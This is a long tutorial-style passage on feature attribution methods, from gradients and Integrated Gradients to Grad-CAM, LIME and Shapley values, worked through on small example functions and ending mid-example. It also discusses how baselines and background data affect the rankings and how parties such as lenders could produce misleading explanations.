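# Feature attribution: ranking the inputs behind a model's decision, testing the ranking by removal, and whether it can be manipulated

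## What is a feature attribution and what is it used for?

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. If a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 40 per cent, the attribution might give a high score to existing debts, a lower one to length of employment and a negative one to savings. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. People want these scores because the most widely used models, deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, perform too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from the model's parameters, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

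### The basic terms

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as a probability of default or a score for the class "pneumonia". A classifier with many classes returns many numbers, and an attribution explains one of them at a time. A feature is any part of the input that can receive a score: a pixel, a word, a column of a loan application. The person who runs the method decides what counts as a feature. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, scored patches of similar neighbouring pixels rather than single pixels, because no reader can take in thousands of separate contributions. But hiding and showing patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch.

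*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a formal definition. For a function F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution relative to a baseline x′ is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). Contributions can be negative. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses flu; sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Sorting the features by contribution, highest first, gives the ranking. The ranking doesn't show the sizes of the contributions, so the second feature may matter almost as much as the first or hardly at all.

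The definition includes a baseline because giving credit requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they consider what would have happened without it. The baseline is the input, or value, that represents a feature's absence. For images, it is usually a black picture. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows this convention and defines the baseline as an uninformative reference input on which the model's score is near zero. Many methods also satisfy completeness, which means the attribution scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline.

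A neutral baseline may not exist, however. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for each. If male is coded as 0, being male gets a score of 0. If male is coded as 1, and the model's coefficients change so that every prediction stays the same, being male gets a score of −10. The score changes because zero no longer means male.

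A method can use background data instead of a single reference point. Background data is a sample of records, often from the training set. The method replaces absent features with values drawn from these records and averages the model's output over the draws. The scores therefore depend on which records are in the sample. If the sample contains only older men, the scores explain why one older man's predicted mortality differs from that of other older men, rather than from everyone's.

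Both approaches create inputs that are part real and part replacement. Some of these are off-distribution, meaning that they resemble nothing in the training data. A photograph with grey holes is one example. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives another, teenage grandmothers, the sort of record that appears when a program changes a person's age but not the family details. The model has to extrapolate on such inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a score might fall after pixels change simply because the training data contained no similar pictures.

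### Two functions to work by hand

Credit is hard to divide even in functions with two or three features. For example, f = 2A + B×C equals 3 at A = B = C = 1 and 0 at the baseline, where every feature is 0, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 3. With the same baseline, h = min(1, B + C) equals 1 at B = C = 1, and either feature alone is enough to produce that prediction.

| Features set to 0 | f | h |
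|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 |
| A | 1 | (not in h) |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 |
| all | 0 | 0 |

The score for A is easy because setting A to 0 lowers the prediction by 2 whatever the values of B and C. But B and C contribute only as a pair, so removing either one or both lowers the prediction by 1. If each feature's score is the drop from removing it alone, the scores add up to 4 for a prediction of 3. In h, the same rule gives a total that is too low. Removing B or C alone leaves the output at 1, so both features score 0.

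Giving B and C half a point each restores completeness in both functions, and it looks fair because the two features play the same role. But this even split is still a convention for dividing a joint effect. The half points alone don't show that in f each feature is useless without the other, while in h either one can be removed without changing the output.

The split also depends on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the product of two features at (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Each pair of scores is valid for its own baseline. If B and C always have equal values in the real data, the middle rows of the table, where one is 1 and the other is 0, describe off-distribution inputs.

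### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution applies to the one input it was computed for. At A = B = C = 1 the value of B matters to f, but at A = B = 1 and C = 0 the output is 2 whether B is present or not. Researchers call the scores for a single prediction local and a description of the model's overall behaviour global. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient is global. Multiplying it by one applicant's value gives a local score, which is how much the feature added to that applicant's prediction compared with a value of zero.

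Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced both global and local pictures for an image classifier. For the global picture, they generated an artificial image that raised the score of a chosen class as far as possible, which shows the class as the network has learned it rather than any particular photograph. For the local one, they mapped the pixels that mattered in a given photograph. Local descriptions can also be combined into a global one, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's score over many inputs or, as Ribeiro and colleagues propose, by showing a user a few representative predictions with their explanations. However, averaging gives a low score to a feature that decides a few cases but is irrelevant to the rest.

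### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on messages held back from training. Their attribution method showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The word has no connection with either belief, but a ranking that puts it near the top is still right about the model. A user who rejected that ranking as implausible would miss the model's reliance on an irrelevant word. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the outcome, so a model could use it to predict illness even though it doesn't cause illness.

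This distinction is easy to miss. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published applied papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that a higher-scoring feature matters more to the underlying phenomenon. Neither claim follows without strong further assumptions about how the data arose. An attribution method changes a number fed into a program, which doesn't by itself show what would happen if the applicant or the patient changed.

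Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that these two aims call for different scores when features correlate. If a method draws replacement values without regard to the features it leaves in place, only features that the model uses receive credit. Correlated features share credit if the method instead draws values that fit the features left in place. In a linear model of five-year mortality, with data on 25,535 people, this second approach gave credit to body mass index although the model did not contain it.

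They then compared the scores on two tasks. In a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average one by one, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the ranking that ignored correlations. For the second task, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that respected correlations recovered more of the 40. The loan result is nearly guaranteed by the test, which changes the model's inputs one by one and so favours a ranking of the inputs that the model uses. The gene result relies on a simulated response. Even so, the two results together are a persuasive demonstration that the choice of score should depend on its purpose.

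It is less clear whether an explanation for a refused applicant should focus on the model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to this focus because many real applications use highly correlated data and the people concerned often cannot change one feature at a time. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job changes income and length of employment together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats the choice as controversial.

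### A short history

The oldest part of the subject comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects before a game with several players (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). It divides the total earnings among the players based on what every possible group of them could earn. The value becomes a feature attribution when features replace the players and the prediction replaces the earnings.

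Work on images began separately. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each, and called the result a saliency map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image to see which ones mattered to the classifier. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the complicated model's outputs.

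Two methods published in 2017 combined these lines of work. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley's value has three properties they thought desirable. They named the result SHAP. Sarpong and Commey point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had earlier explained individual classifications by dividing credit in the same game-theoretic way. The second method, Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It too has a precedent in economics, a rule for sharing the cost of a project among its participants.

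### Who acts on the ranking, and who might want it wrong

A refused loan is the standard example of a decision explained by feature attribution. The demand for explanations comes partly from the law, such as the requirement for adverse action notices in the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an example given in the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues. The applicant reads the top-ranked features as things to fix before applying again, and a regulator may check the same list for signs of discrimination. The lender and the firm that sold it the model both have a motive to mislead. If the model relies on ethnic origin, or on a postcode that stands in for it, a list headed by income and debt hides this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues on models that discriminate on real data while LIME and a version of SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations.

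For a medical scan, the ranking is shown as a heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts a condition from an image could show the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction, which would help the doctor allow for the model's weaknesses. A radiologist has some reason to accept the result if the heatmap highlights a lesion, and a reason to discard it if the heatmap highlights a label in the corner. A vendor would benefit from heatmaps that always highlight anatomy, even if the network relied on a mark left by one hospital's scanner. A person who submits an altered scan to support an insurance claim would also benefit from a heatmap that looks as ordinary as the diagnosis.

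A detector scores network events or files for signs of an attack, and security analysts who have more alerts than they can review sort them partly by the features displayed beside each score. They look immediately at an alert that lists a night-time login from a new country, but may leave one that lists a routine software update until morning. An intruder who cannot prevent an alert therefore gains a lot if its explanation points to something harmless. The intruder can shape only the activity that reaches the detector, whereas a lender controls the model, the baseline and the background data, and so has far more ways to produce the feature list it wants.

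## How do gradient methods rank the features of an input?

A gradient method ranks features by how strongly the model's output F responds when they change. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂F/∂xᵢ, where each slope is the rate at which the output changes as feature i increases slightly and the other features stay fixed. It is quick to compute because the software that trains neural networks already calculates gradients. The software runs the input forward through the network to get the prediction, then works backwards from the prediction to the input, which gives the slopes for all the features in one pass.

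### The gradient and gradient times input

For f = 2A + B×C, the slopes with respect to A, B and C are 2, C and B, so the gradient at A = B = C = 1 is (2, 1, 1). This ranks A first, with B and C tied. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues displays the gradient as an image.

A ranking also needs a rule for negative slopes. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background raises it. They therefore ignored the sign for photographs, so a pixel with a strongly negative slope ranks near the top rather than last, as it would in a signed ranking.

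A slope alone doesn't measure a feature's contribution, because it depends on the feature's unit of measurement. If a bank records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, and adjusts the model so that every prediction stays the same, the slope for income becomes a thousand times smaller. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value removes this dependence. The result, called gradient times input, is the natural extension of coefficient times value in a linear model.

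For f, the products are again (2, 1, 1), which add up to 4 although the prediction is 3. The one point that B and C contribute together counts twice, once through the slope for B and once through the slope for C. Removing each feature alone also gave a total of 4, for the same reason.

Multiplying the gradient by the input has side effects on images. If black is encoded as 0, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background produces a map in which the ball scores zero. As Smilkov and colleagues also note, an edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradient has none there, so a map can look sharp because the photograph is sharp.

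### Saturation

When B = C = 1, a slight change to either feature leaves h = min(1, B + C) at 1, so both slopes are 0, and so is each slope multiplied by its feature's value. But setting both features to 0 changes the prediction from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

It is common in neural networks because they often use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For the values used here, h equals 1 − ReLU(1 − B − C). Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient fails this requirement in their counterexample, the one-feature version 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the slope at x = 2 is 0.

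A confident classifier may hardly respond to small changes in the evidence that made it confident, so the largest gradients can belong to irrelevant pixels. Taking the gradient of the raw class score, before the network converts it into a probability, avoids the flattening caused by that conversion, but not the flattening caused by ReLUs deeper in the network.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by measuring the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. It moves every feature at the same relative pace along a straight line, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The score of feature i is

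IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the distance that the feature travels times its average slope on the way. Completeness follows in two lines:

Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives Σᵢ IGᵢ = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′).

For f with a baseline of zeros, every feature equals α along the line, so the slopes are (2, α, α). Averaging them over α from 0 to 1 gives scores of (2, 0.5, 0.5), which add up to 3. For h, the sum B + C equals 2α. Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5), which add up to 1.

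Software approximates the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the change in the prediction and to add points if the two differ. This check detects errors in the approximation but not a badly chosen baseline.

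The method has exposed faults in networks. One network predicted whether molecules were active against a target such as a protein. When the method was applied to it, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which treated atoms alike if they had the same type and the same number of each kind of bond. The scores helped because someone who knew chemistry found them odd and inspected the network.

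### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a feature equal to its baseline value always scores 0. With a black baseline, black pixels score 0 however much the model relies on them, so the black ball again disappears from the map and the white background gets all the credit. With a white baseline, the background scores 0 instead, and the ball can get credit.

Changing the baseline can also reorder the features without any sign that something is wrong. If B's baseline in f is 1 instead of 0, C gets the whole joint point, as in the earlier product example. The scores become (2, 0, 1), which still add up to 3.

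A baseline with a score near zero can still contain a signal. Sundararajan and colleagues note that someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. Feature scores measured against that picture would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both avoid this problem. They preferred black partly for the map's appearance, since it may show edges more cleanly. For text, they used a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. No real word has this vector, but training tends to leave unimportant words close to it.

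Another remedy, called Expected Gradients, is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. No single colour then scores zero at every pixel just because it matches the baseline, but the scores depend on which baselines are drawn.

### Other routes from the baseline

Completeness also holds on paths that aren't straight. Raising B fully before C gives B a score of 0 and C a score of 1 in f, and the scores still add up to the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only fixed path that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. But points on the line may be off-distribution. From a black baseline, it passes through increasingly bright copies of the photograph, and on some stretches the output barely changes while the gradients still add noise to the scores.

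*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier alternatives. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path step by step to avoid large gradients, but the path can stray into regions where the model behaves abnormally. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it, which reduces noise but loses fine detail. The paper's own method trains a second network to compress and rebuild images, then follows the shortest route through the images this network can produce, so the intermediate pictures should resemble real ones. Zaher and colleagues report maps that look more natural and are harder to manipulate. However, they trained the classifiers on images rebuilt by the second network, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

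*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) keeps the straight line but divides each step's credit differently. It shares the change in the output over a short step among the features, with weights proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ controls how evenly the credit spreads. With this weighting, a sudden spike in one slope disturbs the scores less. Myana, Jha and Wu report better localisation of objects and much greater stability under small changes to the image. On tests that depend only on the ranking of the pixels, the average lead over the next-best method was just 0.44 per cent.

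The formula that makes the scores stable also gives some credit to features that the model ignores, because every weight is positive. With τ = 3, the value that worked across several of the networks tested, a fourth feature with no effect on the output of f would score 0.42, against 0.48 for B. Integrated Gradients would give it 0. Squaring the slopes also removes their sign, so in the model x₁ − x₂ both features receive the same score although one of them lowers the output. This makes the method unsuitable for a user who needs to know what counted against an applicant.

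### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad reduces the noise in a gradient map by adding random noise to every pixel of the input, computing the gradient, repeating this with fresh noise, and averaging the resulting maps. Smilkov and colleagues suggest noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies.

Some methods average the gradient over noisy copies of an input because the gradient at a single input can be unstable. In one experiment, an image was changed too slightly for a person to notice and was still classified correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed significantly. Such an unstable gradient is a poor measure of the pixel's importance, and an average over nearby inputs might be a better one. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the gradient of a different function, the model's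 output averaged over noisy inputs. The resulting map therefore explains a smoothed version of the model. If the software discards the signs before averaging, this interpretation fails.

Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad visually in the original paper, inspecting 200 random images and judging whether the highlights fell on the object. By this criterion, a map that hides a classifier's reliance on the background scores better than one that reveals it. The paper left open whether the noise in raw gradients reflects something true about the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad with about 50 noisy copies of each image, still calls this uncertain.

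Averaging doesn't fix saturation either. In f, the average gradient is still (2, 1, 1). In h, a noisy copy has a non-zero slope only if the noise pushes B + C below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this happens in about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so with the usual 50 copies both features will almost certainly score 0. SmoothGrad can also smooth the gradients inside Integrated Gradients, which deals with both problems, but using 50 copies with 200 points each takes 10,000 gradient calculations.

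### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Each map records where in the image a certain pattern occurs, and patterns in late layers can be as complex as an ear or a wheel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proceed in these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of a late convolutional layer.
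2. Compute the slope of the chosen class score with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the slopes within each map, which gives the map one weight.
4. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to 0.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In the networks tested, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so the smooth heatmap that a doctor sees comes from 196 numbers. The map responds to the class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, the region for "cat" covers the cat. When boxes were drawn around the highlighted regions in a standard collection of photographs, the top prediction had the wrong class or a badly placed box in 56.5 per cent of cases, compared with 61.1 per cent for boxes drawn from plain gradients. This test measures whether the map finds the object, but a classifier may well have relied on something else.

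The averaging in the third step can create false highlights. If a map has two cells, both with the value 1, and the slope is 3 for the first cell and −1 for the second, the average slope is 1. Grad-CAM then scores both cells 1, even though the second cell lowers the class score. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope instead, which gives 3 and −1 (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). For one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture also contributed.

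They prove that their scores match how the network calculates the class score if it has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. In networks that average each map before that final layer, all cells of a map have the same slope, so the two methods agree. However, the proof covers only cells of the last convolutional layer, and each cell may depend on a wide area of the photograph.

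In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that couldn't use the lower part of the image, then tested this family of methods on it. Most of the methods, including Grad-CAM, still gave positive scores to that part. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of heatmaps, because the network was built so that those pixels couldn't affect its output. A heatmap that covers a lesion therefore doesn't prove that the network used the lesion.

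### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

These two methods also work backwards from the prediction, but they replace the slopes with rules for dividing credit inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value, called relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input's value times the weight of its connection.

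The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3 and −2.9, the shares are 30 and −29. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the total in the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5, but they add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. Another variant gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, and a reader can't tell from the heatmap alone which rules they used.

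Sarpong and Commey report that the ε variant reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without constant terms. It can therefore share the same blind spot. In h = 1 − ReLU(1 − B − C), the ReLU outputs 0 at B = C = 1, so the basic rule assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to B or C.

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity on the input with its activity on the baseline. Its main rule replaces the gradient method's slope with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. In h, moving from the baseline of zeros to B = C = 1 takes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, although the ReLU's slope at −1 is 0. B and C therefore score half a point each, as they do with Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT needs far less computation than Integrated Gradients but has the same baseline problem.

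Both methods can give different scores to networks that make identical predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks that, for non-negative inputs, output x₁ − 1 − x₂ if this is positive and 0 otherwise. One subtracts the 1 in its first layer and the other in its second. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with zeros as the baseline, DeepLIFT scores the features (2, −1) in the first network and (1.5, −0.5) in the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. This counterexample refutes Sarpong and Commey's classification of DeepLIFT's main rule as independent of how a network is implemented, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists both methods as dependent on implementation. This matters for an audit because a developer could change the explanation by rewriting the network without changing any decision.

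Each new type of layer also needs its own rule. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, multiply computed quantities, much as f multiplies B by C, and the basic rules don't cover how to divide a product's relevance between its factors. Myana and colleagues cite AttnLRP, which adds rules for this case.

### Access and cost

| Method | Access to the model | Calculation for one prediction |
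|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | gradients at the input | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients at any chosen input | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | the same, plus a trained image generator | a search for the path, then passes at each point on it |
| Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients | gradients and outputs at any chosen input | about the same as Integrated Gradients; 200 points in the tests |
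| SmoothGrad | gradients at any chosen input | about 50 forward and backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | feature maps and gradients at one layer | one forward and part of one backward pass |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | all parameters and the activity of every unit | one forward and one modified backward pass |
| DeepLIFT | the same, on the input and the baseline | two forward passes and one modified backward pass |

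The developer of a model has the access needed to compute its gradient, but a refused applicant or an outside auditor usually has none. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn. This takes one extra query per feature, or 10,000 for a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels. The method fails for collections of decision trees, because their output changes in steps and the slope is 0 almost everywhere. Ranking their features requires larger changes to the input.

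## How do methods that hide or replace features rank them?

Methods that hide or replace whole features run the model on altered inputs and turn the changes in its output into scores. Most need only the outputs, so an outsider who can submit inputs can use them too.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one feature at a time, runs the model again and scores the feature by the drop in the output. For f = 2A + B×C, the scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1. For h = min(1, B + C), both features score 0 because hiding only one of them doesn't change the output. Occlusion therefore misses evidence that occurs twice. For example, if a classifier can recognise a car from either of two visible wheels, both wheels score 0.

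A single pixel rarely matters in a photograph, so occlusion usually hides a patch. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top prediction. In a picture of a car, the strongest pattern in the last convolutional layer was the text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network therefore doesn't reliably show which parts of a picture most affect the output.

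The size of the patch also changes the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 based on the map's appearance, as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the classifier to recognise it, while a large one hides several things at once, so their effects can't be separated.

### LIME

LIME hides random groups of features and fits a linear model to the outputs. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

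1. Divide the input into parts that a reader can take in, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts hidden.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Select a few parts and fit a weighted linear model to the outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

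If all eight on/off combinations of the three features have equal weight, the best linear approximation to B×C is −¼ + ½B + ½C. A adds 2 whenever it is on, so the scores for f are (2, 0.5, 0.5). For h the best fit is ¼ + ½B + ½C, which gives both features half a point. LIME avoids occlusion's blind spot because some of its copies hide B and C together.

These scores change with the width of the neighbourhood. If every hidden feature divides a copy's weight by 3, the scores become (2, 0.75, 0.75) for f and (0.25, 0.25) for h. As σ shrinks further, they approach the occlusion scores. The ranking can also change: in the model 0.6A + B×C, A ranks first when all combinations have equal weight and last in the narrower neighbourhood. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as a heuristic choice that can violate completeness. The narrower fit violates it, since its scores for f add up to 3.5 instead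 of 3.

The running time depends on the model and the number of copies. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction made by 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but an explanation for a large image network took about 10 minutes. They also warn that no linear model will be faithful if the original model is strongly curved even close to the input. The software can measure how well the linear model fits the sampled outputs and show the user the result. For f with equal weights, the linear model misses each of the eight outputs by 0.25.

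### RISE

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible, without fitting a linear model. Masks that hid each pixel independently could change the output erratically, and there would be far too many to sample well. RISE therefore draws a coarse grid of on and off cells, enlarges it with smooth edges and shifts it by a random amount.

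For f, with each feature visible half the time, the RISE scores are (2.25, 1.5, 1.5). A fourth feature that the model ignores would score 1.25, the average output over all masks, so a RISE score is meaningful only relative to the other scores for the same image. When a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, a RISE map showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep. The RISE paper also introduced the deletion and insertion tests, which check a ranking by removing or adding pixels in ranked order.

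### Shapley values

Shapley's value considers every order in which the features could join the input and averages what each feature adds when it joins. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in group S are present. With n features in total, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

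For f, with a baseline of zeros, there are six orderings:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint point goes to whichever of B and C joins second. In h, the point goes to whichever joins first, so B and C again average half a point each.

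Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists the four axioms that single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole amount, which is completeness.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any group scores 0.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

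The two example functions show why the axioms allow only one set of scores. By additivity, the scores for f are the scores for 2A plus those for B×C. By the dummy axiom, B and C get nothing from 2A, and A gets nothing from B×C. Symmetry and efficiency then split the point from B×C evenly between B and C. Since h equals B + C − B×C for features that are 0 or 1, B's score for h is 1 − ½ = ½. Sarpong and Commey give the general argument that every v is a weighted sum of products like these, so the axioms fix the scores for every v.

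### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula needs v for every subset of the features, which means about a million subsets for 20 features and over a billion for 30. One alternative is to sample orderings of the features at random and average what each feature adds to v. The average approaches the exact value as more orderings are sampled, but halving the typical error takes four times as many.

KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does. Equal weights gave the Shapley values for f only because no more than two of its features interact. For A×B×C, equal weights give each feature ¼, for a total of ¾, whereas the Shapley values are ⅓ each. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted fit over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values if a subset with s of the n features has the weight

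(n − 1) / (number of subsets of size s × s × (n − s)).

The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the line to pass through the model's outputs for both and so guarantees completeness. Of the other subsets, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With 10 features, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. LIME gives the most weight to copies with few features hidden.

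Fitting the regression to all subsets would take as much computation as the original formula, so the method samples only a small share of them. The resulting scores are estimates, so a second run with new samples can reverse the order of two features with similar scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with sampled orderings on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. Regression was much more accurate on both, though sampled orderings worked well for small or nearly linear models.

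TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly for collections of decision trees. Whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested along the path to it, and a path in a tree of depth 5 tests at most five features. The algorithm can therefore track the effect of all feature subsets in one pass through each tree. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and depth 5, this product is 400,000, regardless of how many features the data contain.

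TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models and needs access to the trees. It also has two modes, which give different scores when features correlate. One replaces absent features with values from background data. The other follows both branches wherever a tree tests an absent feature and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. A reader who sees only the label "SHAP" can't tell which mode produced the ranking.

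### What replaces an absent feature

The Shapley formula takes v as given, but most models can't run with a column missing. The choice of what to put there can change the ranking more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three separate choices: how to remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. Any removal rule can go with any summary, so Shapley values can be defined for every removal rule below.

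The simplest rule is to replace each hidden feature with a fixed baseline value. Covert and colleagues classify Occlusion and RISE as using zeros, while other image methods blur the hidden region or fill it in with an image generator. A fixed baseline needs only one run of the model per subset, but it shares a weakness with Integrated Gradients in that a feature already equal to its baseline value scores 0.

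Another rule is to train a separate model on each subset of features, so that no hidden feature needs a replacement value. This avoids off-distribution inputs, but 20 features would require about a million models. The resulting ranking also reflects how useful each feature is for training models, rather than how it affects the output of the model in use.

Most software for tabular data draws replacement values from background data in one of two ways. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* compared them. Interventional replacement keeps some features and takes the rest from randomly chosen records. Conditional replacement takes the rest only from records that match the kept features. If the features are independent, both methods give the same scores.

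Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The data also contain a column for overdrafts, which the model ignores. In the records, half the applicants have both and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the outputs and Shapley values are:

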